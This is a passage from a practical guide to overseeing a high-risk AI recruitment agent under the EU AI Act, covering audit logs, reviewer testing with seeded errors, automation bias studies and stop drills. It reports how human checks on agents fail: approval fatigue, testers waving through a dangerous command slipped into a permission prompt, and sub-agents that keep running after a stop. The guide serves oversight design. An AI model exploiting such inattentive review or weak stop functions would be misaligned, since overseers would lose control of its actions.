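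If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may control all the logs. The employer then has little to keep under Article 26(6) and little evidence of its own, so its contract should entitle it to regular copies of the logs. If the employer built the gate, the gate's log may not count as one generated by the high-risk system. It is safer to keep the gate's log and the system's log for the same period, since neither is complete on its own.

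Six months is often too short a time to keep recruitment logs. If an employer deletes the log entries for January's rejections in July, it will not have them when an applicant complains in September.

### A sample log entry

This is the entry for Weiss's decision at 11:25:

```
time:              2028-01-11T11:25:08+01:00
event:             override
case:              applicant 1187, vacancy 32
proposed action:   send rejection
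proposed by:       recruitment agent, release 4.2
final action:      shortlist applicant
reviewer:          h.weiss
authority record:  version 1
evidence:          fingerprint 7c1e...a94b
reason:            licence uploaded at 10:40
earlier entries:   proposal 09:00, approval 10:12, approval void 11:00
result:            rejection cancelled, status changed
```

The version number identifies the document that authorized Weiss to override the agent. The earlier entries are also needed because this one does not show that she first approved the rejection.

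The fingerprint shows whether a document has changed, but nobody can reconstruct the document from it, so the employer has to keep the CV, the licence and the letter for as long as it keeps the log entry. Storing each document once and referring to it from the log is better than copying the whole CV into every entry, which would spread the applicant's personal data across the system.

The gate should also log the actions it refuses. If the agent's account tries to send an email directly, or Weiss tries to approve a case outside her vacancies, the entry shows that there is either a fault or a mistake in the permissions.

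Neither the agent nor the reviewers should be able to change the log. The gate can include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that a later edit leaves a detectable mismatch. It should also log the approval before it sends the letter, and hold the letter if the log is full or not working.

### The draft logging standards

Two draft standards cover logging. ISO/IEC 24970 deals with the technical side, such as what a log entry contains and what triggers one. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects logging to Article 12 and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for part of its requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that this division avoids duplicating work and that the European standard contains the annex that can lead to a presumption of conformity.

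The sample entry has most of the parts that CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lists: the time, the source, the type of event and the data. The draft gives a user override as an example of an event type. It also mentions a severity label, which would help Bakker find urgent technical faults. The provider's technical documentation must explain which events the system logs and why, how accurate the timestamps are, and what happens if the log runs out of space.

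The draft also warns that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. An employer should therefore expect to add log fields in the first few months. For example, it might not think to record whether a CV was scanned until scans start causing errors.

prEN 18229-1 describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working. The account must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. The release number is therefore essential. The settings and the list of tools matter too, because an employer can change both without a new release. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

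Where harm is irreversible, the European draft would also require the provider to plan for logs to last until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. A lost job opportunity is arguably irreversible harm, which is another reason to keep recruitment logs for longer than six months.

Neither draft creates a presumption of conformity yet. prEN 18229-1 entered its public enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists the international standard as a final draft. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. A provider can rely on it for the quality management requirements it covers, but it does not replace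 the standards on logging and oversight.

### Limits on monitoring reviewers

A log that names Weiss 60 times a day is a detailed record of her work, so the GDPR applies to it. The employer needs a legal basis and a stated purpose for the log. It must collect no more than that purpose requires and tell reviewers what it records. To show that reviews are real, the employer may need to record when Weiss opened a case, which documents she opened and when she decided. It does not need her keystrokes, mouse movements or webcam images.

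National employment law can also limit logging. In Germany, for example, the works council has a right of co-determination when an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An employer with a works council should involve it before the developers decide what to log, because removing a field later may mean rebuilding the reports that use it.

Access to the logs should depend on why someone needs them. An inspector investigating one rejection needs the reviewer's name, but the vendor can usually study errors without it. CEN's draft requires organisations to consider these different purposes when protecting log data. Weiss's manager could receive monthly totals for the team and look at individual entries only when a specific concern arises.

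The employer should also be careful about analysing the logs with AI. A tool that scores recruiters on their speed or accuracy monitors and evaluates workers, a use listed in point 4(b) of Annex III. The tool used to check human oversight could therefore be a high-risk system itself.

The GDPR's rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary probably does not justify deleting the logs before six months, because the AI Act expressly sets that minimum. After that, the employer needs a reason for each further month it keeps them, such as the deadline for discrimination claims.

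### Dividing the work between teams

| Team | What it does | When the work is finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | Supplies the hold and stop functions, automatic logs and manuals | The employer can hold an action and stop the agent without calling the vendor |
| Identity and access | Sets up the permissions and the accounts for the agent and its sub-agents | Every permission matches an entry in the record, and the agent cannot approve or send anything |
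| Software development | Builds the gate, the fingerprints, the override and reversal functions and the log | A change to the letter or the evidence voids the approval |
| Operations | Writes the stop procedure, the recovery rules and the continuity plan | Bakker can stop the agent and knows what state each record is in |
| Recruitment and design | Designs the screen and writes the correction letters | A recruiter can find the evidence and change the outcome without help |
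| Legal and data protection | Decides log contents and storage periods, consults staff and checks the vendor's contract | Each field in the log has a purpose and a deletion date |

The identity team can start as soon as the record exists. The developers need its accounts to finish the gate, and the designers can't show the right evidence without the gate's saved copies. Legal staff should start early, because their decisions affect what the developers store. In AESIA's list of documents, the provider writes the manuals for the hold and stop functions, so the employer can ask for both before it signs a contract.

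There is little reliable information on what this work costs. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It also estimated that users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These were forecasts for an average system, and the oversight estimate is too low for the recruitment agent. Its reviewers need 240 hours a month, or 2,880 hours a year, so €8,000 would pay them less than €3 an hour.

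*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a higher range to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 per system, but does not name the source document, and the range does not match the memorandum. According to Mills, the range applies to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and a recruitment agent is not normally subject to those rules. An employer should not base a budget on this range.

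Much larger figures include the cost of a quality management system. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost to a small or mid-sized business at up to €400,000. The think tank CEPS (2021), whose estimates Mueller had used, objected that this was too high. It had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up an entirely new quality system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Only providers need such a system, and those that already have one pay less. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of their impact assessment because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality system.

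Bauer Group's draft *Effort Assessment & Go/No-Go* gives planning figures that are closer to what a project manager needs. For a high-risk system that the provider assesses itself, it estimates 268 to 536 hours at the start and 104 to 208 hours a year. It puts the initial cost at €32,000 to €64,000, or about €120 an hour. These estimates cover compliance with the whole Act, so they don't show what an approval gate or a stop function costs.

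None of these sources measured the cost of building the oversight functions for an agent, and nobody appears to have done so. An employer can get its own figure by first building the hold for one action, such as rejections, and recording the hours each team spends. For this employer, the reviews will probably cost more than the software in the long run. The recruiters spend more time on reviews in one month than the 208 hours at the top of Bauer Group's range for a full year.

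## Testing whether reviewers catch errors and whether the record is true

The gate's log can prove that Hanna Weiss approved a rejection at 10:12 and had the authority to do so, but not that she would have noticed if the agent had been wrong. The authority record has a similar weakness, because it may list powers that nobody has ever tried to use. The employer has to test whether reviewers catch errors and whether they can use the powers listed in the record.

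No article of the AI Act expressly requires deployers to test their reviewers. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, and that the requirement of effective oversight becomes meaningless if nobody checks whether a measure against automation bias works.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre comes close to Weiss's job, and it is the basis for the EDPS's warning that reviewers tend to put their employer's interests before fairness. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the experiment, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who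 had earlier done a timed addition task and played a game about repaying a loan. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had done well.

One group of 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

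Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

But the professionals did not follow the AI blindly. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following its grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust software, rather than automation bias.

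Frequent overrides and a biased result occurred together, which is awkward for an employer. A recruiter who often disagrees with the agent may be correcting its mistakes or following her own preferences, and the number of overrides doesn't show which.

The experiment cannot show how often a trained recruiter would catch a wrong rejection. Participants saw a table of six characteristics instead of a CV, earned only about €4 to €6, and had no training in overseeing the system. In follow-up interviews and workshops, some of them asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. An employer can give reviewers both that guidance and feedback on their decisions.

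### Experts who receive wrong advice

Medical studies measure automation bias more directly, because the researchers know the correct answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of them deliberately wrong. In those 12 cases, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

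*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a milder result. On cases that the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time on their own and 50% with its advice. When the system withheld low-confidence advice, their accuracy was 55%, but this also led them to miss more true cases.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, they corrected a mistake after seeing the advice. Time pressure did not change how often they followed wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

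The 7% from pathology is not comparable to the mammogram figures. It counts all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates the risk when the AI is wrong. The pathologists also made their own estimate before they saw the AI's advice, which may have protected them from following it when it was wrong. This gives some support for hiding the agent's proposal until Weiss has noted her own view.

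*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. Trained recruiters may therefore do better than the headline figures suggest. But an employer shouldn't count on this, because the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work.

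A test should use the real review screen, because the screen's design affects how many errors reviewers correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and a test using a printed list of cases would leave out this effect.

Most of these experiments involve advice that is visibly wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared US military cadets with the general public, found automation bias rates of 9% or less in both groups. An acknowledged limitation is that it tested only whether people follow incorrect advice, not whether they overlook something the system failed to mention. Weiss faces both incorrect advice and omissions, such as when the agent leaves out the last page of a CV without warning.

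### How often people approve what agents ask

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked programmers for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

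Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also there to write code, in an artificial environment where a mistake would have had little consequence for them. Weiss's main task is reviewing, and she has six minutes for each case, so she should do much better than 13.6%. But she can review up to 60 cases a day, so she too can pass 50 decisions, and the employer should check whether she misses more errors in the afternoon.

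The 39% figure gives some support to reviewing an agent's plan before a long task. The comparison is imperfect, since users may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

Experienced users are more likely to stop approving each step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving to monitoring. An agent working alone may also give people more to interrupt.

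The same study examined nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and they cannot show whether the person was paying attention. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. The recruitment agent proposes 2,400 similar emails a month, so that agent is far from typical.

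A high approval rate may be justified, but it limits how many errors reviewers can have caught. If 120 of the month's 2,400 rejections are wrong, recruiters who approve 97% override only 72. Even if every override is correct, they catch only 60% of the errors.

### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, an algorithmic fairness expert at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies cause harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and shifting blame for the systems' failures to the overseers. Hindi (2025) reports in *Green* his later comment that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

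Green proposes that before a public body adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify the choice in writing and show by experiment that the planned oversight works. After adoption, it would keep tracking when staff override the algorithm.

The AI Act addresses part of this objection. A high-risk system must also meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite them. A vendor therefore cannot excuse an inaccurate ranking on the grounds that a recruiter checks it. But Article 14 does not stop a manager from buying a mediocre agent on the grounds that "a human reviews everything", which is the danger Green describes.

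Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute shares many of Green's doubts about overseers and proposes designing oversight to account for their failings. He models it on democracy, which limits officials' power because some will turn out to be incompetent or self-interested. He would require institutions to justify their oversight, rotate auditors, have groups make some decisions, limit each overseer's powers, let affected people appeal, and publish how well the oversight performs. Laux wrote mainly about public bodies, but a company can adapt most of these checks.

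Laux admits that these measures have costs. Auditors who rotate have less time to build expertise, and a group of two is usually too small to judge better than its members would alone. He also warns that tests can create false certainty. People agree that an injury is a bad outcome but disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair.

Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, concludes that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

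Laux and Ruschemeier consider how to prove automation bias in court. One decision will rarely be enough to prove it, so they expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. They also warn that reviewers who fear automation bias may overcorrect and reject good advice.

Each argument implies a different addition to the employer's files:

| Argument | What the employer would write down |
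| --- | --- |
| Green: evidence before adoption | Why it uses the agent at all, and test results showing that recruiters can catch its errors |
| Laux: checks on the overseers | Who audits the recruiters and for how long, and how applicants can appeal |
| Walter: no reliance on failed oversight | The lowest acceptable test result, and what happens to the agent if recruiters score below it |
| Laux and Ruschemeier: evidence for experts | Time stamps, caseloads, and what recruiters learned about automation bias |

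The authority record covers little in this table beyond caseload limits and training. Green's demand is the most useful for a private employer, because a test can show, before the employer buys the agent, that the oversight is too weak.

### Testing with seeded errors

A seeded error is a deliberate mistake that a tester places among ordinary cases to see whether reviewers notice it. AESIA, the Spanish agency, recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into the system for this purpose. AESIA limits the mode to test environments, because a deliberate mistake in the live system could cause a real one. Deployers would use it before release and in training. In AESIA's insulin pump example, the doctor has to notice the unsuitable dose, mark it as wrong and enter the correct one.

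The employer could prepare its test like this:

1. **Choose errors that the agent really makes.** Recruiters' past corrections are the best source. The test might include CVs with a missing last page and jobs where the agent treated a desirable degree as compulsory.
2. **Settle the right answers first.** Two experienced recruiters who will not take the test decide each case separately, and the employer drops any case on which they disagree.
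3. **Include plenty of correct rejections.** Otherwise a recruiter who shortlists everyone would get a perfect score. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers with 100 planted errors, lists its failure to measure false alarms among its limitations.
4. **Copy normal working conditions.** Recruiters use the usual screen and have six minutes a case. They know that the employer runs tests, but not which cases contain errors.

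Fairness is hard to test with single cases. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. If an agent selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, but the difference is one person. A recruiter could reasonably find that result fair, and EU discrimination law has so far relied less on such statistics. The employer should seed factual errors and check for discrimination separately, in the results for all 3,000 applicants.

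Suppose the test has 200 cases, of which 50 contain seeded errors, and the two recruiters share them. This takes 20 hours. They catch 40 of the 50 errors, or 80%. With so few errors, chance has a large effect, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If the recruiters review all 2,400 real rejections and 120 of those are wrong, the result means:

| Detection rate | Wrong rejections caught | Wrong rejections that pass |
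| --- | --- | --- |
| 67% (low end) | About 80 | About 40 |
| 80% (test result) | 96 | 24 |
| 89% (high end) | About 107 | About 13 |

A larger test narrows the range. If the recruiters caught 160 of 200 seeded errors, the interval would be about 74% to 85%, and between 18 and 31 wrong rejections would get past them. With the same mix of cases, this test would take 80 hours.

The average can hide a specific weakness. For example, the recruiters may have caught 36 of 40 ordinary errors but only 4 of 10 errors in scanned CVs. Ten cases are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they are enough to justify checking how the screen displays scans.

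False alarms also add to the override rate. Suppose that in the test the recruiters wrongly shortlisted 6 (4%) of the 150 applicants whom the agent had correctly rejected. At that rate, they would wrongly shortlist about 91 of the 2,280 correctly rejected applicants in a normal month. Together with the 96 errors they catch, this makes about 187 overrides, or 8% of all rejections. If the override rate in the live log is only 1%, the recruiters are probably checking less carefully than in the test, or the agent makes fewer errors than the employer assumed.

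The Act sets no pass mark, so the employer should choose one before it sees the results. It also helps to know how recruiters perform without the agent. Each recruiter can judge half the cases with the agent's proposal and half without it, with the halves swapped between recruiters so that every case is judged both ways. If recruiters find 90% of the errors without the proposal but 80% with it, the agent's advice may be misleading them.

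### Why daily performance may be worse

Weiss will probably be more careful if she suspects a test. Errors are also much more common in the test (one case in four) than in her daily work, where the employer expects one in twenty. People tend to miss errors more often when errors are rare, an effect that *Counting the Bandages* (2026) mentions as a gap in its own experiment. A test with a realistic 5% error rate would need 1,000 cases to include 50 errors, and would take 100 hours.

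Seeded errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that they can make detection look better than it is, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* describes the difference between planted and natural errors as its most important limitation. Both papers appear to concern AI reviewers, but the same problem applies to people, because whoever invents the errors may not think of the ones that matter most. The confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for these problems.

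The best check on daily work is a blind second review. Each month another recruiter judges 100 applicants whose rejections Weiss and her colleague have approved, without seeing their decisions or the agent's. If about 2,200 approvals include 24 wrong rejections, a sample of 100 will contain about one, so finding none in a month proves little. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb for showing that an error rate is below a certain level: the number of error-free reviews needed in a row is three divided by that level. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 such reviews, or 30 hours of work, and the second recruiter may still have missed errors.

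Reviewers' performance can also decline over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent at oversight through practice, and that the AI now does much of the work that gave them that practice. To keep recruiters in practice, the employer could have each one screen 30 applications a month without the agent, which takes three hours.

### Tracing one decision

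An audit of the authority record can start with a single rejection. The auditor should choose it at random, because the recruitment department might pick a tidy one. Suppose that in May 2028 the auditor chooses a rejection email from 14 January:

1. **Email to log.** The auditor finds the email on the mail server and then looks for the matching log entry. An auditor who started with the log would never discover an email that had bypassed the gate.
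2. **Log to reviewer.** The entry names Weiss. Attendance records confirm that she was working that day, so it is unlikely that a deputy used her password.
3. **Reviewer to authority.** Weiss moved to payroll in April, and version 2 of the record no longer lists her. The auditor needs version 1, which was in force in January. It covers this vacancy, and the case was her 41st that day, below the limit of 60.
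4. **Authority to training.** Her training on 15 November 2027 covered release 4.2, which is the release in the log.
5. **Decision to evidence.** The saved CV still matches its fingerprint. A second recruiter reads it and agrees with the rejection.
6. **Record to practice.** The auditor asks Weiss what she would have done if she had disagreed. If she answers that she would have asked Prieto for permission, the record is wrong about how she worked, even though every document is in order.

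The employer can repeat this for a few cases each quarter. At least one should be an override and another should be a decision made by a deputy, since problems are more likely in cases that aren't routine.

### Drills

In a drill, each reviewer uses every power the record gives them. Weiss shortlists an applicant whom the agent proposes to reject, and the tester checks the next morning that the agent hasn't changed the status back. Weiss also cancels a booking, reopens an application and pauses the agent. Then she tries actions that the record does not allow and the software should block, such as restarting the agent or approving a 61st case.

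Most of this testing belongs in a test copy of the system, with invented applicants. The stop function is an exception, because a test copy has different accounts and connections, so a successful stop there doesn't prove that the live one works. The employer should stop the live agent at least once before relying on it, when no applicant is waiting for a message.

The tester should time each part of the stop separately:

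| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14:00 | The test alert goes out |
| 14:07 | Bakker opens it |
| 14:09 | He presses stop, and the gate refuses all new actions |
| 14:12 | The last sub-agent shuts down |

Bakker met his 15-minute limit, but the agent could have kept booking interviews for nine minutes, nearly all of which passed before he pressed the button. A louder alert might shorten that delay, but faster software would hardly help. The tester also checks for half-finished bookings, because the stop must leave the system in a safe state.

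An announced drill on a weekday afternoon tests the best case. The employer should also run an unannounced drill while Bakker is away, to find out whether the alert reaches Nadia Ferri.

### Signs that oversight is failing

Between audits, the employer can look for warning signs in its logs and staff lists. Each sign may have an innocent explanation, which the employer should rule out before blaming anyone.

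| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters approve 99% of rejections | The agent is right that often | A blind second review finds almost no errors |
| Reviews last only seconds | A missing licence decided the case, or the recruiter had already read the CV | The log shows the reason and when she opened the CV |
| The record still lists someone who has left | The IT team closed the account, but nobody updated the list | The log has no decisions under that name after the last working day |
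| The software refuses a power in the record | A recorded limit applied, for example because the post was no longer vacant | The power works in a drill when no limit applies |
| Nobody has ever paused the agent | It has had no serious fault | The vendor's fault reports and the recruiters' corrections show no occasion for a pause |
| One recruiter makes almost all the overrides | Her vacancies attract more scanned CVs | Her colleague overrides a similar share of the same cases |
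| Overrides mostly favour one group of applicants | The agent underrates that group | Recruiters who cannot see names or ages make the same corrections |

The first two signs often appear together. If recruiters approve 99% of the 2,400 rejections, they override 24. If 120 of the rejections are wrong, the recruiters miss at least 96 of them. Ten-second reviews would explain the misses, and reviews may be that short because the employer set the caseload too high.

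### When to suspend the agent or report an incident

Most audit findings need to be fixed but don't need to be reported. But under Article 26(5), the employer must suspend the agent and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority as soon as it has reason to think there may be a risk, even without proof that anyone has been harmed.

When a "serious incident" occurs, the deployer must also immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This part is the most relevant to recruitment because EU law prohibits discrimination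 in hiring.

| Finding | What happens to the agent | Whom the employer informs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The record lists a former recruiter whose account closed on her last day | It continues | The person who maintains the record |
| Recruiters miss most errors in scanned CVs | It stops handling scanned CVs, and recruiters recheck recent rejections | The vendor, and the authority if the fault may put applicants' rights at risk |
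| The stop command leaves sub-agents running | The employer cuts off all access and suspends use | The vendor and, if the fault may present a risk, the authority |
| The agent rejects older applicants more often, and the job requirements don't explain it | The employer suspends use | The vendor first and then the authority, if this is probably unlawful discrimination |

A single wrong rejection is not normally a serious incident, because an employer can misjudge an applicant without breaking the law. A pattern of wrong rejections may be one, even if recruiters approved each rejection.

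Under Article 73, the provider must normally report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner in the most serious cases. An employer that has become the provider must meet this deadline itself. The employer should save the logs, the settings and a copy of the faulty release before anyone repairs the agent, because a repair could destroy evidence of what went wrong. Bakker can suspend the agent on the day he sees the pattern and let the lawyers decide whether the pattern was unlawful.
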